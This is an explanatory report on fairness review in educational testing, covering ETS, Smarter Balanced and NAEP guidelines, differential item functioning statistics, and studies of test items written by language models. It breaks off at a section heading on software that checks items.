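Client preferences matter most when reasonable people disagree. One state may accept a school dance in a reading passage while another rejects it, and ETS follows each client's wishes. However, it does not allow material that encourages hatred or contempt for a group.

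Reviewers sometimes weigh the factors differently, so ETS has procedures for handling disputes. Item writers cannot review their own items, and developers cannot choose who reviews the items they submit. If a reviewer challenges an item, it cannot be used until the dispute has ended and the outcome is recorded. ETS has found that reading the guidelines is not enough training, so it recommends that trainees practise on items with subtle problems and debate them. ETS treats recurring disputes as a sign that the guidelines are ambiguous or incomplete.

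### Names for groups, and how often to include them

ETS generally recommends referring to groups of people by the terms their members prefer, and it is conservative about terms whose usage is still changing. It prefers "enslaved person" to "slave" and "a person who is blind" to "the blind", but notes that some people would rather put the disability first, as in "autistic person".

Terminology changes quickly, and organisations don't always agree on it. Smarter Balanced accepts "Latinx", but ETS tells writers to check with the testing programme before using it, because the word isn't widely used among the people it describes.

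People may feel alienated from a test that leaves out their group, so ETS also has numerical goals for tests designed mainly for the United States. About 10–15% of the items that mention or show people should include someone with a disability, and about a third should include members of underrepresented racial or ethnic groups. If 60 of the 200 items in a bank mention or show people, six to nine should include a disabled person and about twenty should include someone from an underrepresented group.

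The one-third goal matches ETS's estimate of these groups' share of the US population. The disability goal is much lower than the share of Americans with a disability, which ETS puts at 26%, and ETS doesn't explain why in the guidelines. People whose names are part of the subject matter, such as Avogadro in "Avogadro's number", don't count toward the goals. ETS also considers the status of the people named, so a generic woman's name in one item doesn't balance Albert Einstein in another.

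A reviewer can't apply these goals to one item at a time. One item about a man repairing a car is fine, but fifty of them and no female mechanics would be a problem. Smarter Balanced sets no percentages, but it also aims for balance across the whole pool of items. Its tests are adaptive, meaning a computer chooses each pupil's items during the test, so developers can't balance each pupil's test by hand.

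### Smarter Balanced, NAEP and tests for other countries

Smarter Balanced bases its rules on much the same barriers as ETS does. The mathematics problems in its guidelines are especially useful, and several appear in both an unacceptable and an acceptable version.

| Unacceptable | Objection | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Find the congruent triangles in a drawing of seismic bracing | Few children know what seismic bracing is | Find the congruent triangles in a drawing |
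| Work out how long a car was in a parking garage from the times on the ticket | Too wordy, and unfamiliar to many children | Work out how long Sandip was in the library |
| Write an expression for how long a modem takes to send Y bits | Pupils may waste time wondering what a modem is | Write an expression for how long Lee takes to walk Y miles |
| Give the probability of drawing an ace from a deck of cards | Not all pupils know what is in a deck | The same question, after stating that 4 of the 52 cards are aces |

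The mathematics is the same in both versions of each pair, unlike in some of the published rewrites described earlier. But the pairs are only illustrations, and Smarter Balanced gives no results from pupils who tried both versions.

Smarter Balanced considers a topic fair if pupils have learned about it in class. For example, a pupil who has never seen the sea should know from school what an ocean is. By this standard, the science teacher's item about boiling water on a mountain is fair to pupils who live on a plain. Setting the item on a ski trip would be a mistake, because Smarter Balanced counts ski trips as luxuries that may make some children feel excluded.

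Core Knowledge's *Smarter Balanced Confuses Fairness and Validity* challenges that standard, calling the assumption that pupils have met the concepts in class "a big if". It cites a survey of elementary teachers in which 60% said that struggling pupils missed social studies to get extra help with English or mathematics, and 55% said that they missed science. The pupils most likely to do badly on a reading test may therefore have had the fewest chances to learn about oceans. Putting the necessary facts in the passage helps, but a pupil who already knows them probably still reads it more easily.

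According to Smarter Balanced's *Test Fairness*, reviewers check each item against an accessibility checklist and a bias and sensitivity checklist, and it must meet every criterion on both before field testing. ETS, by contrast, says that compliance with many of its guidelines is a matter of degree.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that measures pupils' achievement across the country. A 2002 law requires its items to be free from racial, cultural, gender or regional bias and to be "secular, neutral, and non-ideological". The National Assessment Governing Board's *Item Development and Review Policy Statement* (2002) explains what these words mean. Items may mention religion but may not support or oppose any religious view. They may not favour a political party or a single perspective on a controversial issue, and they may not ask pupils to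 reveal their own or their families' beliefs.

Items may still cover political topics. An item may ask for arguments for or against Woodrow Wilson's decision to enter the First World War without asking for both. The Board also reviews the whole pool of items in each subject for balance.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when statistical analysis finds that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The Board does not automatically delete such an item. Reviewers look for an explanation and may keep the item if it validly measures what the Board intended. NAEP also reuses some items from as far back as the 1970s to track changes in achievement. ETS generally accepts these even if they break its current guidelines, because new items could not measure the same trend.

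A phrase can pass one set of rules and fail another. The Governing Board accepts "shaped like a Christmas tree" because it judges that the phrase doesn't promote a religion. Smarter Balanced advises against "as colorful as an Easter egg" because some pupils may not understand it.

The guidelines differ more seriously over values. Smarter Balanced describes itself as an anti-racist organisation and prioritises topics that promote diversity, inclusion and empathy. ETS also encourages diversity, but its rules for school tests warn against preachy or moralistic texts. A passage about the benefits of appreciating other cultures might therefore suit Smarter Balanced but be risky for some of ETS's clients. For NAEP, the passage's suitability would depend on whether reviewers thought it took a side on a controversial issue.

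ETS does not expect its American rules to suit other countries. Its international manual fixes only the general principles: measure what matters, and avoid irrelevant cognitive, emotional and physical barriers. Developers in each country decide how to apply them. The manual gives developers the American guidelines to accept, change or reject, along with questions to answer, such as which topics are too divisive and which groups need special attention. ETS expects a test for Qatar to need different rules about offensive topics, and notes that in some countries a test must not criticise the royal family. Physical barriers should vary least between countries, because poor eyesight, for example, causes much the same difficulties everywhere.

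ETS says that writing local guidelines will probably take several months, and recommends involving teachers and people from the country's main regional, ethnic and religious groups. The one limit it sets on these guidelines is that no test should express or incite hatred or contempt for people because of characteristics such as religion, gender, disability or sexual orientation.

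## Whether fairness reviewers find the items that disadvantage a group

Fairness reviewers try to predict which items will disadvantage a group. After people have taken the test, statisticians can look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able people from different groups are not equally likely to answer an item correctly. Reviewers and statisticians often pick out different items, and sometimes both are right.

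### Calculating differential item functioning

Statisticians usually compare two groups at a time. The *focal group* is the one they suspect is at a disadvantage, and the *reference group* is often the majority. A common method is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical research. It has three steps:

1. Sort the test takers into levels by total score, so that each level contains people of similar ability.
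2. Within each level, work out each group's odds of success: the number of people who answered the item correctly divided by the number who didn't. Divide the reference group's odds by the focal group's to get the odds ratio for that level.
3. Combine the levels into a single odds ratio, α (alpha).

The formula for the last step is

α = Σ(R₁F₀ / N) / Σ(F₁R₀ / N)

where R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of people in the reference group who answered correctly and incorrectly at a given level, F₁ and F₀ are the same for the focal group, and N is everyone at that level. The Σ means adding up the results for all the levels. If α is 1, people with similar scores have the same odds of success whichever group they belong to.

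Suppose 300 people from each group answer an item, and we sort them into three levels.

| Total score | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong | Percentage right, reference / focal | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 30 | 45 / 105 | 40% / 30% | 1.56 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 60% / 50% | 1.50 |
| High | 120 / 30 | 35 / 15 | 80% / 70% | 1.71 |

Overall, 67% of the reference group and 43% of the focal group answered correctly, a gap of 23 points. But at each score level the gap is 10 points. The rest of the overall gap exists because more of the focal group had low scores. There are 200 people at each level, so the top of the formula is 10.5 + 15 + 9 = 34.5 and the bottom is 6.75 + 10 + 5.25 = 22. Dividing gives an α of 1.57, so the odds of answering correctly are 57% higher for reference-group members than for focal-group members with similar scores.

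Test developers usually convert α to another scale, as Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, explain:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α)

A negative value means the item favours the reference group. DIF is negligible (class A) if the absolute value is less than 1 or the value is not significantly different from zero. It is large (class C) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other DIF is intermediate (class B). The value in the example is −1.06, which is significantly different from zero, so the item is in class B.

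The method can miss biased items. If an item favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers, the differences can cancel out. A worse problem is that the total score used to match people comes from the same test. If every item put the focal group at the same disadvantage, their total scores would fall too, and no single item would stand out. In the online tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. But it is necessary only if the total score is a fair basis for matching people.

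### Comparing reviewers with the statistics

Schoener (1984), in *A Comparison of Statistical and Judgmental Methods for Identifying Item Bias*, asked 24 judges to review a 125-item mathematics test. Eight were black, eight were white and eight were Hispanic, and half of each group were women. Schoener also gave the test to 1,064 high school students and looked for DIF in 121 of the items, using an item response model rather than Mantel-Haenszel. The model estimated each item's difficulty separately for each group.

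Thirty-three items counted as biased under the broader of two definitions, which required objections from at least two judges of the same ethnic group. Using statistics, Schoener identified 31 items by comparing black students with the rest, and 21 by comparing male with female students.

Agreement between the judges and the statistics was barely better than chance. Schoener measured it with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The four values ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and none was significant. A kappa of 0.12 means that about 11 items were on both lists, compared with the eight or nine expected by chance.

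The statistics are also an imperfect standard. When Schoener split the students into two arbitrary halves, the same method flagged ten items, though there was no real difference between the halves. Some of the 31 flags are therefore probably false alarms, but the pattern among them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 20 items that were unexpectedly hard for the other students were all among the first 65, on whole numbers and fractions, while the 11 that were unexpectedly hard for black students were all among the later items, on decimals, percentages and word problems. A reviewer looking for offensive or unfamiliar wording would have little reason to object to an arithmetic calculation.

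Reviewers do much better when the researchers decide in advance which items are flawed. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, Engelhard and colleagues (1999) gave 39 trained review committee members 75 items and asked them to look for eight kinds of cultural flaw and eight kinds of technical flaw. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they were better at finding cultural flaws than technical ones.

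That shows trained reviewers can apply a set of rules, but not that the items they flag disadvantage anyone. High accuracy is also easy when flaws are rare. If ten of the 75 items had a particular flaw, a reviewer who never reported it would be right 87% of the time.

In *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013) studied how well reviewers detect problematic items in hiring tests and what effects those items have. In the first of their two studies, students acted as reviewers, and their demographic characteristics predicted the quality of their reviews less well than other individual differences did. This finding is relevant to testing organisations, which often try to recruit diverse panels. Diversity may still help a panel notice more kinds of problem or earn the public's trust, but it doesn't guarantee that each member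 reviews well.

In the second study, people took tests that contained insensitive items. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the items showed no DIF between men and women and provoked no negative reactions. The result covers only men and women, so it can't rule out effects on other groups, such as religious minorities or young children. But it counts against the assumption that insensitive content generally lowers the scores of the people it might offend.

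Comparisons on tests already in use are harder to interpret because reviewers have usually removed the items they considered worst, and nobody knows whether those items would have shown differential item functioning (DIF). A fair evaluation of the reviewers would have to include the items they reject.

### Why both can be right

An item can be offensive without affecting anyone's score. If a punctuation item contains the phrase "lady lawyer", some test takers will find it condescending and still put the comma in the right place. Camilli (2006), in a handbook chapter also called *Test Fairness*, notes that statistical analyses rarely detect offensive or culturally insensitive items. A reviewer can still reject such an item because test takers deserve respect.

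An item can also show DIF without looking unfair. Camilli explains this by supposing that the item requires a second skill as well as the main one. In the simplest case, the gap between people of equal main ability is

gap = s × (m_R − m_F)

where s is how strongly the item depends on the second skill, and m_R and m_F are the reference and focal groups' average levels of that skill among people of equal main ability. The gap disappears if the item doesn't depend on the second skill, or if the groups are equally good at it.

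In the earlier kilometre item, the second skill is knowing the metric system, and stating the conversion in the stem reduces s to about zero. But the formula can't show whether the second skill belongs in the test. Somebody has to decide that from the definition of the construct, because if the skill belongs, deleting the item would make the test worse.

An item that shows no DIF may still be unfair. Camilli warns that labels such as race cover people with very different experiences. An item set on a ski trip may confuse poor children of every ethnicity, and a comparison of ethnic groups would detect only part of that effect. DIF is also difficult to calculate for small groups, because it requires responses from at least hundreds of people in each group.

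### Finding words associated with DIF

Maeda and Lu tried to predict DIF from an item's wording alone, which would let writers revise the item before any pupil answered it. They used 42,180 English and mathematics items from US state tests for grades 3 to 11. The items' writers had followed fairness guidelines, so the researchers expected any remaining bias to be rare. Between girls and boys, only about 6% of the items reached the threshold for intermediate DIF.

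They trained a language model called DeBERTa on about 80% of the items to estimate how likely each item was to favour either group. They then used a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the model's prediction, and tested the results on items the model had not seen.

R-squared was highest for the comparison of girls and boys. This table shows four of the eight comparisons, with some of the words the model associated with each group's advantage.

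| Groups | R-squared | Words favouring the first group | Words favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls / boys | .32 | narrator, summarize, feelings | growth, rounded, nearest |
| Asian / White | .20 | spelling, punctuated, multiplication | read, sentence, Karen |
| Hispanic / White | .16 | equation, quotient, product | rounded, phrases, underlined |
| Black / White | .11 | quotient, divide, fraction | grams, clock, John |

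R-squared was between .04 and .12 for the other four comparisons (poverty, disability, learning English and Native American pupils). The Native American comparison had the lowest R-squared and by far the least data, with an average of 166 pupils per item in the focal group.

Most of the words are ordinary school vocabulary. "Summarize" appears in writing items, and girls tend to write better than boys with the same overall score. Such items show DIF because writing is a small part of the test, so the overall score mostly reflects other skills. Maeda and Lu conclude that many of the words mark minor topics the developers included on purpose. They suggest this is why reviewers so often find nothing wrong with items that show DIF. Schoener's arithmetic results, in which DIF differed by topic, seem to fit this explanation.

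A few of the words seem more like ones a fairness reviewer would question. The names John, Karen and Aaron tended to appear in items that favoured White pupils. In one item, the model associated the phrase "dog walks" with an advantage for pupils without disabilities. But these are correlations, so changing John to another name may have no effect. Developers could test this with a paired experiment like the one described earlier for item-writing flaws.

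Some of the words, such as "a" and "is", mean nothing. The word scores also depended on chance in the training. Scores from two runs of the same procedure correlated at only 0.60, so the researchers averaged them. They also left out the reading passages that accompanied 37% of the items, because long texts would not fit into the model. Reviewers are likely to find much of the upsetting content in passages.

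Maeda and Lu suggest using the method to screen drafts or to highlight words for people reviewing items with DIF. The second use seems safer for now, since pupils' responses have already shown something to explain. The researchers also warn that their model learned from carefully reviewed items written by people. It may therefore miss even blatant bias in AI-generated items.

### The dispute over sensitivity rules

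In *The Language Police* (2003), the education historian Diane Ravitch argues that sensitivity rules censor tests and textbooks and make them bland. Ravitch served on the National Assessment Governing Board and saw reviewers reject passages for a proposed national reading test. One passage told the true story of a blind man who climbed a mountain. The reviewers objected that it implied blind people were at a disadvantage and that it favoured children who lived near mountains.

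The two objections need different kinds of evidence. Developers could test the claim about mountains by checking whether children from flat regions did worse on the items than equally good readers from mountainous ones. That kind of analysis couldn't settle whether the story insulted blind people, and many readers would consider it a compliment. The studies by Schoener and by Grand and colleagues support part of Ravitch's case, because they suggest that reviewers' objections are a poor guide to which items distort scores. The loss of a good story matters more if removing it doesn't make the scores fairer.

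Camilli defends reviewers against the complaint of "political correctness" by arguing that they are only applying the normal professional rule against irrelevant difficulty, which includes distracting or offensive language. Developers should also document the reviews in detail so that the public can spot reviewers who are too zealous or too lax. ETS likewise warns its reviewers against applying the guidelines too zealously.

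Such warnings are sensible but go against the reviewers' incentives, because an offensive passage they miss may end up in the news, while hardly anybody hears about a harmless passage they reject.

*It Ain't Near 'Bout Fair*, a 2023 paper on reviewing tests from an antiracist perspective, starts from the same incentives but reaches a very different conclusion. It argues that developers write their guidelines out of fear of losing contracts, which it calls a "fear-orientation", and that they should adopt a "justice-orientation" instead.

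One of the paper's examples is Smarter Balanced, which lists pregnancy among the topics to avoid. Pupils taking its tests will therefore never read about a pregnant woman running a meeting or waiting in a coffee shop, although 86% of American women aged 40 to 44 have given birth. Another example is the rule against mentioning painful experiments on people. That rule would exclude the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government researchers left black men untreated, even though the study helps explain why review boards must now approve research on people. The paper proposes replacing the ban with a warning against gratuitous use.

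Ravitch would probably agree with much of this, but she wants good literature and accurate history, chosen without regard to pressure groups of the left or right. *It Ain't Near 'Bout Fair* instead calls for tests that actively challenge racist stereotypes and expose injustice, for example with material about pupils protesting against unequal discipline or dress codes. It describes this approach as openly political, which would be hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that NAEP items be neutral and non-ideological.

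Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, put more emphasis on culture than on politics. They argue that the definition of the construct may prevent some people from showing what they know, because much of the US curriculum reflects a middle-class, European-centred view of knowledge. As an example, they say that wild rice, which American Indian communities in Minnesota have cultivated for centuries, could supply contexts for items in science, mathematics, history and reading. They also describe work by Hawaiian educators that led to tests, some of them bilingual, based on local culture and the language of instruction.

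This approach is easiest to defend when the test takers share a culture, as in the Hawaiian example. In a statewide test, a context familiar to one group will be strange to another, and an item about wild rice might cause the same problem as one about a ski trip. Supporters can reply that existing items already favour the majority's experience, and that a range of contexts would at least spread the disadvantage across groups. DIF statistics can help test whether an unfamiliar context makes an item harder, but they can't show which contexts belong in the curriculum.

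ETS takes the newer criticism seriously but has not adopted it. In the foreword to its 2022 guidelines, ETS describes the traditional aim as equal treatment, partly through doing no harm to any group, and acknowledges growing calls for a more active, antiracist approach. ETS says it is not yet clear how to apply such views to a test, or how anyone would evaluate whether the result was fair. It therefore calls the edition "transitional" and admits that the latest revisions may not be enough.

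## What goes wrong in items written by language models

Items written by language models are usually grammatical and clearly worded, and reviewers often can't tell them from human ones. Their faults tend to show up when someone works out the answer, compares the item with the curriculum or gives it to students. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that most relied on experts' opinions instead of learners' answers. The studies reported error rates from under 1% to 45%, a range too wide to predict how a particular model will perform.

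### Generated TIMSS items in Polish schools

TIMSS is an international test of mathematics and science run by the IEA, an association of research institutions. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write items in Polish for the fourth-grade test. Their report for the IEA, *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, dates from September 2025, but the model wrote the items in 2024, so the results are already out of date.

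The researchers first asked ten experienced teachers, five for each subject, to rate 160 generated items and 40 real ones. They had generated the 160 items with four prompts, which contained zero, one, three or five real TIMSS items as examples. The ranges in the table span the averages for the four prompts.

| Share of ratings | Mathematics, real | Mathematics, generated | Science, real | Science, generated |
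|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 85–95% | 92% | 82–90% |
| Clear | 86% | 81–94% | 82% | 73–82% |
| Suitable difficulty | 91% | 72–84% | 82% | 62–68% |
| Ready to use | 66% | 46–63% | 58% | 39–51% |

The generated items came close to the real ones on correctness and clarity but did worse on difficulty. The last row is weaker evidence, because the teachers often disagreed about which items were ready. Their agreement was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.20 in science, where 1 is perfect agreement.

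For the pilot, the researchers mixed 96 generated items with 96 real ones. A short prompt produced 32 of the generated items and a longer prompt another 32. The teachers had rated the other 32 highly. In autumn 2024, 1,201 fourth-graders in southern Poland took the test on computers. Each pupil saw about a quarter of the items, so about 300 pupils saw each one.

The researchers then fitted the two-parameter model described earlier. They counted an item as too easy if its difficulty b was below −2, too hard if b was above 2, and weak if its discrimination a was below 0.5.

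| Problem | Mathematics, real (47 items) | Mathematics, generated (48) | Science, real (48) | Science, generated (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Too hard | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Weak or negative discrimination | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Poor fit to the model | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| A distractor that under 5% of pupils chose | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| At least one problem, including DIF | 18 | 23 | 19 | 32 |

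Chance could explain the overall difference in mathematics (38% against 48%), but probably not the one in science (40% against 67%). The generated mathematics items were often too easy, especially the multiple-choice ones. In science, 9 of the 16 generated constructed-response items were too hard.

Comparing the distractors of the real and generated mathematics items is misleading. The real items seem to have had worse distractors, but more of them were multiple-choice (33 against 25), and the researchers did not check the distractors of items that at least 85% of pupils got right. Many of those easy items were generated.

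Muszyński and colleagues call their study a worst-case scenario because nobody edited the generated items. But before the pilot they had removed items with repeated options, false statements or no correct answer, and a third of the set consisted of the teachers' favourites. The real items had a bigger advantage, since they had passed years of review and piloting. Human first drafts would have been a fairer comparison, since developers of US state tests reject about a third of the items people write for them.

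The real and generated items measured nearly the same thing. Estimates of pupils' ability from the two sets correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science.

The teachers' comments and the researchers' own checks turned up several recurring faults:

- **No correct answer.** Three kilograms of apples cost 12 zlotys and two kilograms of pears cost 8. The item asks for the total price of one kilogram of each, which is 8 zlotys, but the options are 4, 5, 6 and 10.
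- **Several correct answers.** An item asks which process is essential for plant survival and offers photosynthesis, cellular respiration, transpiration and pollination. In another, the correct sum of 123 and 456 appears twice.
- **Distractors that don't match real mistakes.** The options for 7 × (3 + 2) are 21, 25, 35 and 50. One teacher expected the most common mistake to be ignoring the brackets, which gives 23.
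- **Wrong level.** One item asks how many blocks are in three rows of four, which the teachers considered suitable for second grade. Others use words such as "ecosystem" and "molecule" that Polish pupils learn later.
- **Repetition.** About 10% of the generated items were close duplicates of others, and the model kept returning to topics such as electrical conductance.

A few items made no sense. In one, pupils must find the largest number they can add to 84 to get a multiple of 4, but there is no largest number. When the researchers gave the item back to the model, it answered "4", even though it had just listed 8, 12 and 16 as numbers that would also work.

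Choosing items by expert rating helped only in science, where 8 of the 16 items teachers rated highest had a statistical problem, compared with 12 of 16 from each of the two new prompts. In mathematics, 10 of the 16 highest-rated items had a problem, compared with 6 and 7 from the two new prompts.

### Comparisons in medical and dental education

Medical teachers have run many of the recent comparisons. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Damor, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited generated items on root canal treatment and related topics at an Indian dental college. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, 2026) tested items that doctors in Singapore had edited. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and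 colleagues, 2026) used a Swiss national examination in gynaecology and obstetrics to test generated items that experts had revised and selected.

| Study | Model | Items, generated / newly human-written | Test takers | Correct answers, generated / human | Discrimination of generated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, July 2026 | 30 / 30 | 100 dental interns | 84% / 72% (medians) | Lower |
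| Sze | ChatGPT-5.1 | 30 / 30 | 73 doctors | 64% / 70% | Probably lower |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12 / 14 | 304 candidates | 85% / 74% | Similar |

The dental study is especially useful because it tested a 2026 model. Two outside experts approved all 60 items without changes. Ten other reviewers guessed who had written each item and were right 29% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Yet 11 of the 30 generated items discriminated poorly, compared with two of the human-written ones. In five generated items and no human-written ones, each of the three distractors attracted fewer than 5% of the interns.

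The Singapore items were slightly harder than the human-written ones but worse at separating strong doctors from weak ones. Average discrimination was 0.09 for generated items and 0.18 for human ones, a difference that narrowly missed the study's corrected threshold for significance. Reliability was 0.38 for the generated items and 0.60 for the human ones, although the margins of error overlap. If those figures are right, a test would need about 116 generated items, or 48 human ones, to reach a reliability of 0.70. The doctors rated both kinds of item as equally clear and relevant, so their ratings would not have revealed the difference.

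In the Swiss examination, the generated and human-written items had similar discrimination, but the generated items had been heavily selected. The researchers had to generate 90 drafts to get 45 worth sending to the review board. The board approved 23, and the examination used 12. Human experts wrote 25 drafts, and the board approved 15. So 26% of the generated drafts and 60% of the human ones were approved. Even after this selection, the generated items were easier, and more of them had no working distractor.

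Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 2026 trial, randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to one of two mock examinations, one written by ChatGPT and checked by Google's Gemini, the other written by senior medical students. The human items discriminated only slightly better and took 20 minutes each to write, compared with four for the AI items. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found no significant difference between teachers' items and those from a model trained further on material from the field, but neither set discriminated well. These results depend on the quality of the human items, so a model that matches senior students or weak faculty items may still fall short of trained item writers.

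### What the flaw checklist catches and what it misses

The faults fall into four groups: surface form, factual correctness, fit to the learning objective, and repetition across a set. The 19-criterion flaw checklist covers surface form well and the other three poorly.

| Kind of fault | Example | Closest criterion on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | The key is longer than the distractors | "Longest option correct" |
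| Factual correctness | No option gives the price of the fruit | "More than one correct", the criterion on the number of correct options, but the reviewer has to solve the problem |
| Fit to the objective | A second-grade multiplication item in a fourth-grade test | None |
| Repetition | Two items ask for the area of a rectangle measuring 8 cm by 5 cm | None |

The Swiss researchers' reasons for rejecting 45 drafts give a rough idea of how common each kind of fault is. They cited low cognitive complexity 27 times, structural flaws such as clues and implausible distractors 24 times, factual errors, clinical irrelevance or unclear case descriptions 12 times, and duplication of existing content 7 times. The reasons total 70 because some drafts had more than one fault. Only the structural flaws, about a third of the total, clearly belong on the checklist.

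Generated items can look better than human ones when judged by the checklist alone. *A Cross-Disciplinary Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of GenAI-Created Multiple Choice Questions* (Perich and Rajasekhar, 2026) compared 1,252 items by GPT-4.1-mini with 313 by subject experts in computer science, data science and discrete mathematics. Software checked each item for the 19 flaws, and an item passed if it had no more than one. In computer science, 88% of the generated items passed, compared with 84% of the experts' items. Across all three subjects, the generated items had fewer clarity problems but more accuracy problems and slightly more clues to the answer.

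No students answered these items, and the researchers work for the publisher that makes the generating tool. The results also depend on how well the software detects each flaw.

**Factual correctness.** Reviewers can check most of the wording rules by reading the item, but to check the answer key they have to answer the question. Sometimes the item doesn't contain enough information to do that. An early study, *Generation and Assessment of Multiple-Choice Questions from Video Transcripts* (Arif, Asthana and Collins-Thompson, 2024), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write items from the transcripts of data science lectures. One item asks, "What is the precision of the orange class in the displayed example?" The lecturer was pointing at a picture that the item doesn't include.

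Two graduate students reviewed 100 of the GPT-3.5 items. One found that 9% depended on missing context, and the other found 11%. An LLM judge put the figure at 17%. Arif and colleagues had to add a criterion for this fault because the checklist's 19 criteria don't cover it. Implausible distractors, which the checklist does cover, were more common in the same items, but the students disagreed about how common. One found them in 23% of the items and the other in 46%.

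**Fit to the objective.** An item can be clear and correct but test the wrong thing. In *A Comparative Study of AI-Generated (GPT-4) and Human-crafted MCQs*, Doughty and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 long instructions and the learning objectives of programming courses. The items generally matched the objectives and had clear wording, one correct answer and good distractors. These results are also dated, but they show that a model can avoid this fault when it is given the objective.

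Perich and Rajasekhar report that 97% of their generated items matched an objective. However, GPT-4.1-mini judged the matches. It had also inferred the objectives from the textbook, and a teacher might have chosen different ones.

**Repetition.** A criterion applied to one item at a time cannot detect duplicates. When Perich and Rajasekhar ran the same prompt four times for a section on Python, each run began with a question about what the equality operator does in an "if" statement. One version passed all 19 criteria, and the other three might have passed as well, but a quiz needs only one of the four.

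In the Polish pilot, pupils who got one of the two 8-by-5 rectangle items right were more likely to get the other right than their general ability would predict. The second item therefore added less information than the statistical model assumed, and such duplicates can make a test look more precise than it is. All the pairs with this problem were AI-generated, including two about electrical conductance.

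### Putting the guidelines into the prompt

In the Polish study's pilot, giving the model general guidelines as part of a longer prompt did not reduce the number of items with statistical problems. The longer prompt also described the content more fully, specified the item format and asked for more challenging items. Of its 32 items, 19 had at least one statistical problem, compared with 18 of the 32 from the short prompt. Asking for more challenging items also had little effect. The longer prompt produced seven items that were too hard and five that were too easy, compared with eight and three for the short one.

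This does not show that guidelines are useless, because the longer prompt changed several things at once and the short one already contained some important rules. The short prompt required plausible distractors similar in length to the key and included, in capital letters, the rule that exactly one option must be correct. The prompt for the first round of items had the same capitalized rule, but that round still produced items that broke it.

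More examples didn't reliably help either. Of the four prompts tested, the one with three examples produced the highest share of ready-to-use mathematics items (63%) but the lowest share of ready-to-use science items (39%). The science prompts in that round mistakenly included definitions of mathematical thinking, which may have affected the result.

The US research organisation WestEd made a more direct comparison with reading passages. Its staff wanted passages for English tests that suited each grade and supported items on the required skills (WestEd, *Fine-Tuning Models in a Secure AI Environment*, 2025). According to Quesen (2026), in *Responsible AI in Education*, they first gave a model passage-writing guidelines, good examples and the school standards. The passages averaged 70% on a scoring guide, compared with 73% for passages written without this material. Quesen doesn't name the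 model or say how many passages WestEd scored. The comparison also dates from 2023–2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

WestEd then retrained a model on selected examples labelled with their reading difficulty, reading standards and depth of knowledge. This improved the passages' grade level, length and format, but not how well they reflected different pupils' lives. *Developing Standards-Aligned Assessment Content with AI*, a WestEd conference paper from April 2026, also concludes that light customisation alone doesn't solve the problems with readability, grade level and cultural relevance. WestEd is now trying to change the setting of passages that have already passed review, and plans to study whether the items keep their statistical properties after the change.

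Guidelines probably work best when they set rules that a model can follow using only the text itself, such as a word limit. The model may still break these rules. Perich and Rajasekhar's prompt banned "only", "never" and "always", but one of the resulting keys is "Only the first branch that evaluates to True". That answer would be less accurate without "only", however.

Distractors are harder to write because the model has to know what students get wrong. The dental prompt and the rules for human writers both required plausible distractors, yet only the generated set included items in which every distractor failed. The model and the human writers also received the same guidance in Singapore. An instruction to write plausible distractors doesn't specify which mistakes last year's class made, and supplying those mistakes might help more than adding general rules.

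Perich and Rajasekhar included the rules in every version of their prompt, as did the dental and Singapore studies, so their results don't show how much the rules improve the items. To measure that properly, researchers would have to give one current model the same topics with and without the rules, then pilot both sets of items.

### Which faults are likely to last

The elementary mistakes in the Polish study are the least likely to recur in current models. A model from late 2026 should rarely leave out the right price or repeat an option. In the dental study, experts found no factual errors in the 30 items by Claude Sonnet 5. That is encouraging, but a model that makes an error in one item out of twenty would still write 30 items without one about a fifth of the time.

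Pictures were missing from Arif and colleagues' items partly because the model was given only a transcript. A model with access to the slides could describe the picture or leave it out of the item. Without the slides, even a very capable model may be unable to identify what the lecturer was pointing at.

Weak distractors and unsuitable difficulty seem more persistent. They appeared in items written by GPT-4o in 2024 and by Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, although the later result comes from one subject at one college.

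Repetition depends on how people use the model as well as on its capability. Muszyński and colleagues requested one item at a time, so GPT-4o had no access to the items it had already written. Damor and colleagues kept all the items on a topic in one conversation to prevent duplicates. Developers can do the same, or compare the finished items with one another before review.

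## How software checks items against the multiple-choice rules

Applying the 19-criterion flaw checklist to a bank of 10,000 items means making 190,000 decisions, and researchers have written programs to make them. In 2026 Moore and Diana reviewed fourteen studies of these programs and of how the flaws they flag relate to students' results. The review is a useful guide, but Moore co-authored five of the fourteen studies, including its main reference point.

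### Three ways to reach a decision

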